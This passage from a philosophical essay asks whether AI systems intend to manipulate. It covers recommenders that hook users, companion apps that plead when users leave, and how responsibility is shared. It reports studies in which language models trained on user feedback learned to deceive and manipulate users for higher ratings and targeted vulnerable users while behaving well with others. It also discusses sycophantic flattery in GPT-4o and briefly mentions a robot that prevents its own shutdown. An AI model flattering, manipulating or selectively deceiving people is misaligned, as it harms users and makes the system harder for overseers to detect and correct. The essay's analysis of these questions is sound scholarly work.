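The table gives the expected clicks for each pair of videos. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a moderate user who clicks provocative videos with probability 0.65 instead of 0.5.

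| Day one, day two | At 0.5, hooking possible | At 0.5, no hooking | At 0.65, hooking possible | At 0.65, no hooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm | 1.2 | **1.2** | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Calm, provocative | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Provocative, calm | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Provocative, provocative | **1.4** | 1.0 | **1.55** | **1.3** |

At 0.5, the best plan is to show provocative videos on both days. The first one gets 0.1 fewer expected clicks than a calm video would, but it raises the second day's figure from 0.6 to 0.9. If provocative videos left people's tastes unchanged and the developers retrained the system, it would choose calm videos, which would get 1.2 expected clicks over the two days, compared with 1.0 for provocative ones. Removing the hooking effect changes the system's choice, so that effect explains why it originally chose provocative videos.

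At 0.65, the system chooses provocative videos with or without the hooking effect. The user ends up just as hooked as before, but by the adaptation test this is now a side effect. The test doesn't detect that the same system would have hooked a less willing user to get the second day's clicks.

Repeating the test with different users reduces the problem. With these numbers, hooking explains the choice when the moderate user's probability of clicking a provocative video is between 0.3 and 0.6. Below 0.3, the loss on the first day outweighs the gain on the second. Above 0.6, the system would choose provocative videos even without the hooking effect. An auditor who tested the system only on people who already liked provocative videos would therefore conclude that hooking never explained its choices.

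How far ahead the system plans also matters. A recommender that maximises only the current day's clicks would show the 0.5 user calm videos on both days and never hook him. It would show the 0.65 user a provocative video on the first day and hook him by accident. The recommender that plans for both days would show the 0.65 user the same videos, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching what they show him.

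### Intention as a reason for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, use a similar idea to define intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to be paid anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, because he would still burn the garage if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

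This definition tests for intent by guaranteeing an effect, rather than removing it as the adaptation test did in the previous example. Suppose the 0.5 user will be hooked by the second day whatever he sees on the first. Showing a calm video and then a provocative one now gives an expected 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 clicks, more than the 1.4 from the recommender's original plan. The recommender no longer has a reason to start with a provocative video, so by this definition it intended to hook him. For the 0.65 user, starting with a calm video would give 1.5 clicks under the same guarantee, but starting with a provocative one would give 1.55, so hooking him again looks like a side effect.

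Agents often have several reasons for one action. Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to pay less tax, and she also ends up on a mailing list. Ward and colleagues therefore count several outcomes as intended together if guaranteeing all of them would make another action just as good, but guaranteeing only some of them would not. Alice does not intend to end up on the mailing list, because guaranteeing that outcome would not make another action any better.

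This refinement changes the result for the 0.65 user. Starting with a provocative video instead of a calm one brings more clicks on the first day and a hooked user on the second. If only the first day's clicks are guaranteed, the calm start totals 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.3, and if only the hooking is guaranteed, it totals 1.5. Guaranteeing both brings it to 1.55, equal to the original plan, so both effects count as intended. This is similar to the unanimous hiring panel, where every vote contributed but no single vote was decisive.

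A hooked user has no value to the recommender that considers only the current day, so the refined definition still classifies the hooking as a side effect. The definition therefore classifies two systems differently even though they behave identically with this user. Applying it requires knowing what each system values or testing the right combination of outcomes, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

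The definition also covers steps towards a goal. If a robot gets beans and stops anyone from switching it off before it finishes, all in order to fetch coffee, it intends both steps. Lucky results are not intended. If the student fell asleep at two with autoplay running, the extra hour of watching might count towards the recommender's reward, but the recommender did not intend it if the app would have kept playing no matter what the recommender had chosen.

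### Testing real systems for intention

Because researchers can rarely read a system's beliefs directly, Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the definition. They fix an outcome in advance and see whether the system then acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree if the system always acts optimally once the outcome is fixed and changes its behaviour only to do strictly better. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, at best.

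A system's reward can be a poor guide to its aims, as an experiment with the video game CoinRun shows. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for running right, even though it had been rewarded for getting the coin. A program trained with coins in many places went for the coin wherever it was.

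Ward and colleagues also tried their test on GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him to seek help.

Another of their examples is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives and refused because he already knew how. A more plausible explanation is that the added sentence made it clear to GPT-4 what the text was, or led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

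A test on the chatbot that praised the man's plan would face the same difficulty. A researcher could tell it that the man had already resigned and see whether it still called the plan courageous. But that news would change both whether praise could affect his decision and what a considerate reply would be. A better experiment would keep the conversation the same and change only the consequences of the praise during training.

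### Ashton's definitions from criminal law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from what courts treat as intended, and includes some outcomes that Ward and colleagues exclude. For direct intent, an agent must have had an alternative, be able to observe or infer the result, foresee that its action could cause that result, and aim at it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Direct intent also covers means as well as ends. An English court held that a man who bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had intended to corrupt a public official.

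Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent considers almost certain. Ashton's main example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows they will if the plane explodes. Even if the bomb is unreliable and probably won't go off, he obliquely intends their deaths, because they are almost certain if his plan works. Bob's destruction of Alice's car could also be obliquely intended.

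Under this rule, whether a recommender intends to hook the 0.65 user depends on what it predicts. A system that forecasts the change in him and goes ahead anyway would obliquely intend it, even if the change made no difference to its choice. A system that has learned only which videos get clicks may predict nothing about him. Ashton notes that some of the most successful game-playing programs learn this way, without explicitly predicting the results of their actions. A rule based on foresight could therefore reward companies for building systems that foresee less, unless it also took into account what the company could have foreseen.

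Ashton's definition of direct intent is too broad because it allows a court to infer an aim if the agent had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this means that Bob aimed to destroy the car, since leaving the garage alone would have been safer for it. Ashton defends the clause on the grounds that courts reason this way when they cannot know what a defendant was thinking. As a definition, though, it turns nearly every foreseeable and avoidable side effect into an aim, leaving few to count as oblique intent, even if it may be a sensible way to gather evidence.

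Ashton's account of ulterior intent helps with influence that a system would seek only if it needed to. An agent has ulterior intent if it is already committed to an action in a foreseeable situation and would intend the result in that situation. The recommender that plans for both days may already contain a rule for hooking less willing users, even while it serves only users who need no hooking. Ashton thinks such commitments may be easier to prove for an algorithm with a fixed policy than for a person. He also warns that punishing such commitments would resemble punishing crimes before anyone commits them.

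### Experiments on learned influence

Researchers have built settings that reward influencing users, to test whether systems learn to do it. Krueger and colleagues began with a game in which a program plays repeatedly against its own previous move, choosing each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in that round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by a whole point. The researchers set the learning program to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, and ordinary learning programs almost always did.

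Adding population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best, changed the result. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, scored well and were copied. With large populations, cooperation became common, although the reward stayed the same. Q-learning is another common method, which estimates the value of each action. Learners using it cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even without the population. A developer can therefore reward a system only for immediate results and still get behaviour that increases its later rewards.

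They then simulated a news service. Seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. A small neural network chose the articles and was scored on how well it predicted clicks. They ran 20 trials of population-based training, each with 20 networks, and matched each trial with one that used the same random seed but no population-based training. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it produced more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was below that.

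Because readers' interests also drifted in the ordinary runs, drift alone doesn't show that a system pursued it. The extra drift under population-based training is better evidence, since it appeared when the researchers changed what training could select for. They also moved the learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This greatly reduced cooperation in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

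Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, found a pattern much like the two-day example. Their Q-learning recommender consistently learned to use its early recommendations to polarise simulated users, so that later recommendations matching the new views succeeded more reliably. They concluded that methods other researchers had proposed for building such recommenders did not adequately prevent this.

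In both studies, the researchers decided how easily the simulated users would change. The results show that learning systems can find and use opportunities to change users without being told to look for them, but can't show how often such opportunities arise with real viewers, or whether commercial recommenders plan far enough ahead to exploit them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) studies conversation rather than recommendations. Language models trained on feedback from simulated users in practical settings reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

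This selectiveness makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of conversations are affected, a random sample of 100 has about a 13% chance of containing none. The selectiveness is also evidence that the models were not simply manipulative by habit, because they used the tactics where the tactics raised the score. Researchers could confirm this with the adaptation test by training the same models with vulnerable users whose ratings did not respond to manipulation, and checking whether the targeting disappeared.

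### The GPT-4o update as a case from deployment

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a similar case from outside the laboratory, but its causes are much harder to isolate because the update combined the new thumbs-up signal with other changes. OpenAI called the resulting flattery unintended.

That describes what people at OpenAI meant to do, but training may have selected for flattery even if everyone at the company disliked it. If users gave higher ratings to replies that praised them, the new thumbs-up signal created an incentive to praise them. OpenAI withdrew the update by restoring the earlier model, which undid all the changes at once, so the withdrawal does not show how much of the flattery came from this incentive. Training the same model again with only the thumbs-up signal removed would be a clearer test.

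Even if that test showed that the ratings had produced the flattery, its influence on people's decisions might still be a side effect. Suppose the man with the resignation letter gives the chatbot a thumbs-up as soon as it praises his plan. The rating rewards the chatbot for pleasing him, whether or not he resigns the next morning. Training on such ratings would produce the same praise even if it pleased users without ever changing what they did.

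So training could select for pleasing him while his resignation remained an accident. The distinction would be harder to draw if the praise made him more confident and that confidence led to the thumbs-up, because a change in his beliefs would have helped earn the reward. OpenAI's account does not establish which happened. The difference has practical consequences for developers. Collecting ratings a month later, when users know how their decisions turned out, might discourage bad advice, but it would also reward replies that change what people do and how they remember it.

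### Whether a system that passes the test intends anything

On a functional view, a system's intentions depend on what it does and why. If a recommender would stop showing provocative videos once they stopped hooking people, then hooking people is part of its reason for showing them, and "intention" is shorthand for that fact. Ward and colleagues argue that a definition researchers can test on behaviour lets them use the word precisely without settling what goes on in a machine's mind. Carroll and colleagues treat intent as one of four elements of manipulation, and say a system has it if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. They add that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers.

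Ashton argues that intention doesn't need a human brain. His examples are corporations, to which the law already attributes crimes, and New Caledonian crows, which bend wire into hooks to reach food. He concedes that someone could reply that corporations consist of people with their own intentions. The crows are a better example, but someone who thinks intention requires a mind can keep that view by granting that crows have minds.

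On a mentalist view, an intention is a state inside an agent, such as a commitment it has made and can recall, act on or give up. Passing the test is then at most evidence of an intention. Ward and colleagues allow for this view, since they distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from intentions for the future and from intentional mental states.

The mentalist can also object that too many things adapt. If birds had different eyesight, moths would have evolved different camouflage, but natural selection doesn't intend to fool birds. Training a recommender is a similar process. The network that picks the student's clips tonight may be fixed, in which case it would keep showing cliffhangers even if they suddenly lost their effect on her, until further training changed its choices. The network passes the test only together with its training, and it is strange to say that this combination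 has made a commitment. "Function" describes such a case better, because it means that the effect explains why the network is as it is, without implying that the network has anything in mind.

The objection is weaker when a system adapts without further training. GPT-4 changed its advice within a single exchange when it learned about the ambulance, as a person with the same aim would have done. If a chatbot flattered a hesitant user, switched to warning him about what he would miss when flattery failed, and stopped once he agreed, the functional case that it intended to persuade him would be strong. A mentalist would still ask whether the system internally represented the user's agreement as a goal and kept that goal from one reply to the next. Researchers could look for such a state in the model's internal workings, which Carroll and colleagues consider a promising way to measure intent.

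## Whether there can be manipulation without an intention to manipulate

Researchers may never agree on whether a chatbot that flatters a hesitant user intends to persuade him, but many people would call the flattery manipulative anyway. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires an intention. If it does, and the chatbot has none, then those people are wrong.

### Between persuasion and coercion

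The essay collection *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) begins with Shakespeare's Iago, a standard example of a manipulator. He plants a handkerchief to make Othello believe that Desdemona has betrayed him. He neither reasons honestly with Othello nor threatens him.

Many writers therefore place manipulation on a line between rational persuasion and coercion, as Klenk (2024) explains in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. Persuasion, on one common account, improves a person's understanding of his situation. Coercion leaves his judgement intact but reduces his acceptable options to one. Suppose a friend helps the man with the resignation letter see from his bank statements that he can't afford to leave. The friend has persuaded him. An employer who threatens to ruin him if he leaves has coerced him. A colleague who doesn't want his workload and makes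 him feel like a traitor for going has manipulated him.

The line helps sort examples, but it doesn't define manipulation, because some influences between its two ends seem innocent. The philosopher Robert Noggle's example is dressing up for a job interview. Wearing a good suit is neither an argument nor coercion, yet few people would say the candidate manipulated the interviewer.

### The argument from intention

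The argument that AI systems cannot manipulate anyone is that manipulation requires an intention to manipulate, and AI systems have no such intention. On this view, people may still use AI systems to manipulate others.

Several well-known definitions support the claim that manipulation requires intention. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Targeting a weakness is purposeful, and the definition treats the technology as a manipulator's tool.

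Noggle's definition, which Anne Barnhill summarises in a chapter of the 2022 collection, also requires an aim. He holds that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the manipulator thinks apply to them. An advertisement that gives workers a reasonable fear of losing their jobs is not manipulative on this definition, but one designed to frighten them more than the facts warrant is. Noggle accepts the awkward consequence that a racist who stirs up fear he sincerely believes is appropriate isn't manipulating his audience.

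Intention also seems to explain why accidental influence doesn't count as manipulation. In *Manipulative Machines*, another chapter of the collection, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues describe Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, feels afraid and changes her step. They also describe Daniel, who has left a destructive relationship that involved heavy drinking. He sees a stranger in a shop who looks like his former partner, and suddenly wants to buy a drink. The mud and the stranger make Jane and Daniel think or feel in ways that are bad for them, but neither manipulates them. The obvious explanation is that neither was trying to have an effect.

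However, many defenders of this view don't require an intention to manipulate. For Marcia Baron, it is enough that the manipulator intends to get the other person to do something and has too little concern for that person as someone who makes her own decisions. Kate Manne adds that the motive can be unconscious. Her example is Joan, who sends lavish presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan doesn't consciously want them to feel guilty, but Manne still considers the presents manipulative.

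This weaker requirement makes the argument about AI harder to defend. The argument now holds only if a recommender lacks even the aim of getting people to keep watching, and on the functional definitions of intention, some recommenders have that aim. Baron's other condition raises a different problem. Pepp and colleagues point out that a machine can lack concern for someone, but calling its concern "insufficient" may imply that it ought to have had more.

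*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". Anyone who tests a language model against this definition needs a way to decide which of its outputs are deliberate.

### Definitions based on the influence

Other philosophers focus on manipulation's effect on the person. In earlier work, Barnhill defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably against her interests. She left open whether it also requires an intention. Allen Wood rejects that requirement. He thinks advertising as an institution manipulates people by undermining their ability to choose rationally, even if no individual could be said to manipulate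 them.

Read literally, definitions like these make the streak of mud a manipulator. Pepp and colleagues avoid this by counting an influence as manipulation only if the behaviour or feature that produces it exists or occurs partly because it tends to have that influence, either on this person or on others like her. The mud doesn't meet this condition, because its effect on superstitious pedestrians is no part of why it looks like a crack. Joan's presents do meet it, because whatever she tells herself, she gives them partly because they tend to make neglectful relatives feel guilty.

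In the terms used earlier, the influence must be a function and not a side effect. The words "others like her" matter for AI because a recommender may show the student a cliffhanger that has never influenced her before. It does so because cliffhangers kept similar viewers watching, which is enough to meet the condition. The adaptation test is one way to check such an explanation.

The condition doesn't require a mind, so it also applies to some unexpected cases. For example, if a bird's belief can fall short of an ideal, camouflaged moths are manipulating birds. Someone who accepts this is using "manipulate" to describe a kind of process rather than to accuse anyone.

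Pepp and colleagues suspect that the word "manipulation" covers a cluster of related ideas, and they ask which concept would be most useful. They favour one that doesn't require intentions, because it would pick out systems that repeatedly have bad effects and regulators wouldn't have to guess at mental states. They don't insist that people already use the word this way. They also consider whether "the algorithm manipulated me" is loose talk, like saying that a thermometer tells the temperature. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short post about the chapter, they concede that without a better definition we may have to admit that "we don't really know what we mean".

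### Klenk's indifference view

Michael Klenk's definition also omits intention, but it doesn't require the influence to leave anyone worse off. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) defines manipulation as influence that has a particular goal, where the purpose of revealing reasons to the target does not explain the choice of means. Revealing reasons means showing people what grounds they have to do, believe, want or feel something.

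The goal can be a function. If a website makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel, its design is explained by the function of keeping subscribers, even if no single designer had that intention. Klenk's main AI example is YouTube's "watch next" system, which selects videos that increase engagement, regardless of whether a video, such as an extremist one, gives the viewer any reason to watch it.

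A case from the philosopher Moti Gorin shows how far this definition departs from the others. A politician gives voters sound arguments, but only because she has worked out that they will win her the election. If slogans worked better, she would use them instead. Klenk thinks something about her conduct is still manipulative, although the voters may end up better informed.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether what he says is true. Klenk's manipulator similarly doesn't care whether you see good reasons, as long as you do what he wants. Klenk used to call this attitude "carelessness", but the word suggested laziness, and manipulators like Iago plan with great care.

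### Carroll and colleagues' four axes

Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition. They describe four features that a definition of AI manipulation might include, and they find difficulties with each:

- An incentive to influence people can't be strictly necessary, because a network with random settings could in principle produce highly manipulative output by luck.
- Intent is hard to measure, but a definition without it would cover a system that tried a harmful trick once while exploring at random and never used it again.
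- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. She might be unaware of its training, of how it makes choices or even that it exists, and it isn't clear which of these matters. Asking her could also prompt her to report an influence that she had not noticed.
- Harm, like the size of an influence, depends on the chosen comparison, and people will also disagree about which changes in someone's opinions are harmful.

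Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential to manipulation. They argue that a person who knows about an influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while one who knows about it and doesn't accept it has been coerced. This division doesn't fit the guilt-tripping colleague. The man may know exactly what she is doing, resent it and stay anyway, though he is free to leave. Barnhill uses guilt trips to argue that manipulation can be blatant.

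Leaving harm out of the definition would also create a problem, because harmless influence could then count as manipulation. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence on users as manipulation, to be safe. Carroll and colleagues reply that this would include a system that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster. Such a system is meant to change what pupils believe, and pupils can consent to it.

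### Companion apps that plead when users say goodbye

The best evidence on blatant influence by chatbots comes from apps that offer friendship or romance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps reply when someone says goodbye. The researchers first checked how often people do so, and found farewells in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot, 11.5% of 20,810 with the well-being app Flourish and 11.8% of 2,198 in an earlier experiment. Longer conversations were more likely to include one.

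They then tested six popular companion apps with 1,200 farewells. The apps answered 37% of them with one of six emotional tactics. Some messages appealed to guilt ("You're leaving already?") and others to curiosity, for instance by mentioning a selfie the user might like to see. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, which lasted four exchanges before the goodbye, so the 37% may not hold for people who have used an app for months.

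In experiments with 3,300 adults in the United States, such replies increased engagement after people said goodbye by up to 14 times, on measures such as time spent and messages sent. The absolute increase may be small, since someone who would otherwise have left at once has a very low baseline. Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, explained why people stayed.

The last experiment is the most relevant to whether manipulation must be covert. The tactics that kept people talking also made them more likely to see the app as manipulative, to say they would stop using it and to speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive. If people can recognise a plea as manipulative while it is influencing them, manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Someone who thinks it does could answer that the company's commercial motive remained hidden, but many users of a free app with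 advertisements probably guess that too.

The study doesn't establish why the apps plead with users to stay. The companies earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay. Someone may have written instructions to delay goodbyes, or training on engagement may have favoured such replies. Or a model playing an affectionate partner may have been imitating fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. The definitions differ on whether the pleading counts as manipulation under these three explanations.

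### Six cases compared

The table applies four definitions to the same cases. "Covert exploitation" is Susser and colleagues' definition, "attempt" is Noggle's, "bad influence with a function" is Barnhill's with Pepp and colleagues' condition added, and "indifference" is Klenk's. The autocomplete in the table picked up its slant from its training text without anyone noticing.

| Case | Covert exploitation | Attempt | Bad influence with a function | Indifference |
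|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained on watch time | Only if the company knowingly exploits a weakness | No, unless someone wants viewers to choose badly | Yes, if clips rank highly because they make it harder to stop | Yes |
| Chatbot that praises a rash plan | No, nobody targeted the man | No | Yes, if training favoured praise because it made users overconfident | Yes, if training favoured praise for its effect on users |
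| Autocomplete with an accidental slant | No | No | No, its effect on opinions does not explain the slant | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Alarm clock | No, the sleeper knows what it does | No | No, she is better off awake | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Politician with sound arguments | No, she exploits no weakness | No | No, the voters reason well | Yes |
| Companion app that pleads | Only if a designer intended it and an open plea can be covert | Only if a designer wanted users to feel undue guilt | Yes, if the pleas are there because they keep users talking | Yes, on the same condition |

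Carroll and colleagues' four axes of incentive, intent, covertness and harm describe these cases but do not settle which of them are manipulation. The recommender has an incentive, and it is fairly covert because the student never sees the lists it would have shown other people. Whether it has intent depends on whether it plans, and the harm depends on what she would have done that evening without it. The chatbot may have an incentive to praise, but its intent is uncertain. The man may not realise that ratings shaped the reply, and any harm depends on how his business turns out. The accidental autocomplete can be covert and harmful without incentive or intent. The alarm clock has none of the four, since no training shaped it. The politician has incentive and intent, but she harms nobody and conceals only her motive. The companion app pleads openly, and it has a clear incentive if its developers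 trained it on engagement.

The definitions differ most on the recommender. One that only finds clips the student enjoys is not manipulative by Barnhill's standard but is by Klenk's. They differ less on autocomplete. Opinionated writing assistants shifted people's views in experiments, but none of the four definitions clearly counts this as manipulation if the slant is accidental. That changes if someone adds a hidden instruction to argue for one side in order to change users' minds, even though the text on the screen and its effect on the writer could be exactly the same.

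### Whether the indifference view covers too much

The alarm clock is a serious problem for Klenk's account. Its maker chose a loud noise because it wakes people, not because it reveals reasons. The interview suit raises the same problem, as does a charity that tests two colours for its "donate" button and keeps the one that brings in more money. Designers routinely choose whatever works best, so on a literal reading of the account, nearly everything they optimise to affect people would be manipulative.

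Klenk can't easily dismiss this objection, because he raises it himself against a broad definition that Zachary Kenton and others proposed in 2021 for the sake of safety. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, he argues that their definition would count too many things as manipulation and impose too many requirements on designers. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he acknowledges that his own view also has to avoid classifying AI systems as manipulative too broadly, which he calls a "key challenge".

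As a first step, he proposes comparing the means the influencer chose with the means someone would choose to reveal reasons. This works well for the alarm clock, because anyone who wanted to show a sleeper that it was time to get up would have to wake her first, and would probably also use a noise. It works for the recommender too. Someone who wanted to help the student see whether she had reason to continue might show her the time and the length of the next clip, and would not start a cliffhanger automatically.

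But by this comparison Gorin's politician isn't manipulative, because someone who wanted to reveal reasons to the voters would choose the same sound arguments. To count her as manipulative, Klenk has to ask instead what she would do if unsound arguments worked better. That concerns her character more than anything she has said to the voters, and she may never face the choice. Klenk could stop counting her as manipulative, which would matter little if the aim is to assess technology. The case of the button is less clear, because someone who cared only about revealing reasons would have no preference between the colours, and the proposal doesn't yet include a rule for ties.

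Another reply is to accept the broad classification but say that not all manipulation matters much. Klenk suggests something similar in his 2022 chapter, allowing that nudging and flirting can involve a wrong so small that they are acceptable overall. This reply is consistent, but calling something manipulative would then no longer imply that it was seriously wrong.

A third option is to apply a demanding standard only to machines. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to people. This would let a candidate wear a good suit but require a company to justify its chatbot's charm. It would not help with the donation button, because a company might choose that design with or without AI. The comparison with reason-revealing means seems the most promising of the three, because it distinguishes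 among optimised designs instead of condemning or excusing them all.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Even if no AI system can manipulate, a person might still be manipulated by one. In his 2022 chapter, Klenk distinguishes what a manipulator does from what happens to the victim. He argues that a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and an injustice need not be intended.

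Suppose Desdemona, in *Othello*, really had been unfaithful. Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. If he had formed the same belief after a bad dream, the result would be just as tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. Klenk concludes that it matters how a belief came about, and that it makes no difference whether Iago is a man or a machine.

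The weak point is the phrase "in the right way". Klenk discusses David Enoch's example of a hostage whose captor locks her in a cellar with a piano, and who comes to love playing it. An injustice caused her love of music, but that love isn't a manipulated desire. Klenk says the injustice doesn't explain her love of music in the relevant sense, but doesn't fully explain what that sense is. Klenk's chapter also implies that low bridges manipulate city residents if the bridges unjustly keep some residents from reaching a public beach. This is hard to accept, because the residents may know exactly what is stopping them, and their judgement is unaffected. Blocking their way is a different kind of wrong from manipulating them.

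The distinction between manipulator and victim is still useful without Klenk's theory of injustice. If training favoured cliffhangers because they weaken viewers' ability to stop, the student has been subject to a manipulative influence in Barnhill's sense, as amended by Pepp and colleagues. This is true even if the recommender has no mind and no engineer thought of exploiting tired people. Calling the influence manipulative describes the effect and its origin, but saying that the recommender manipulated her also makes a claim about an agent, which needs separate evidence.

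There may also be a human manipulator. Baron, replying to Wood, thinks it better to say that advertisers manipulate people than that advertising does. By her standard, the video company's managers could have manipulated viewers without intending to keep anyone from sleeping. They intended to make people watch longer, and if they gave too little thought to viewers who wanted to stop, that might be enough to count as manipulation.

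### What a plain description would lose

Barnhill now doubts that philosophers should spend much effort defining manipulation. She thinks they are unlikely to agree, and that agreement might not help much, since what matters in practice is whether an influence is bad, why, and who should do something about it. She also sees a danger in a precise definition, because if researchers decided that manipulation must be covert, they might stop examining an openly racist advertisement that people had rightly complained about.

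One of Barnhill's examples is Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, which sent undecided voters information about his positions on the issues they cared about most. If everything in the messages was true, whether they were manipulative depends on the definition used and on how well informed a voter ought to be. Barnhill would set aside whether to call the messages manipulative and ask whether it is a problem that voters saw only the policies they were likely to favour.

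The same approach works well for companion apps. A product manager could write that the app answers goodbyes with appeals to guilt, and that users stay out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment. Unlike the word "manipulative", this description suggests a specific remedy, and she could remove the messages without deciding whether the app had manipulated anyone.

Klenk defends the word "manipulation" in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024). He argues that there are too many practices to evaluate one at a time, and that a general concept shows what microtargeting, nudging and gaslighting may have in common. A regulator who has understood one case can then recognise another that looks different. Some rules also depend on the word, including the European Union's ban on certain manipulative AI practices, so lawyers can't stop using it.

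His defence works only if the cases share a feature that the word "manipulation" refers to, and there is some evidence that ordinary usage doesn't supply one. In an unpublished experiment that Klenk describes in his 2022 chapter, participants agreed that a set of stories involved manipulation but disagreed about whether this was because the victim had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Klenk takes this as a reason to look for a deeper common factor, but it may equally be a reason to specify which of these one means when calling a system manipulative.

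## Who is responsible when the influence passes through a person's own choice

The video company could admit that its recommender subjected the student to a manipulative influence and still deny that anyone is to blame for her lost sleep. Its engineers never meant to keep her up, the recommender is software, and she was the one who kept watching. Cases like this seem to leave a responsibility gap, and the argument for one has four premises:

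1. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could foresee it.
2. The developers neither controlled nor foresaw this particular influence on this particular person.
3. The system is not the kind of thing that can be morally responsible.
4. The person didn't know how the system was influencing her, so she isn't responsible for the result either.

If all four are true and nobody else was involved, no one is responsible. But other people are usually involved. Managers chose watch time as the recommender's target, and an employer bought the hiring tool.

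### Elevators and killer robots

Matthias published the original version of the argument in *The responsibility gap* in 2004. We normally hold a machine's operator responsible if the machine works as its maker specified, and the maker responsible if it doesn't. The operator has control over the machine because she knows from the manual what to expect. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a learning elevator leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The elevator had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, so its maker could neither predict nor prevent the delay.

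Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He considers blaming the designers, the commanding officer and the machine, and rejects all three. Since he thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

Neither example has a human choice between the machine and the harm. Nobody persuaded the executive to wait, and the soldiers had no say in the bombing. Both philosophers briefly mention people who decide with a machine's help, though. Matthias considers having an expert check the diagnoses of a program that detects lung cancer, but sets this aside because the program is meant for places that have no expert. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who relies on software to tell friends from enemies, and leaves open whether we could blame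 the pilot if the software misled him. The pilot is in a similar position to the manager with the ranked list of applicants.

Applying the argument to influence therefore adds another candidate for responsibility, the person who made the choice. The fourth premise is meant to rule that person out.

### What the developers could foresee

Suppose the video company surveys its viewers and estimates that, of every million who open the app after eleven at night, 30,000 stay at least two hours longer than they meant to when autoplay is on, and 20,000 do when it is off. The company can then predict that about 30,000 in every million will overstay, and that turning off autoplay would reduce that number by a third, even though nobody there can predict that the student will be one of them.

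Matthias dismisses this kind of foresight in a footnote. He says that even if 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, errors are still possible, so the figure doesn't help to settle who is responsible. He is right that the elevator's maker did not control how long this executive waited, but blame doesn't normally require such detailed control. We blame a driver who reads messages at the wheel for injuring a cyclist, even though she couldn't foresee which cyclist she would hit.

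Some philosophers would blame the driver only for the risk she took, and treat the collision as bad luck. On their view, she is no more to blame than a driver who read messages and hit nobody. The company would then have less to answer for, but it could still be at fault, because exposing a million people to an avoidable risk can itself be wrong.

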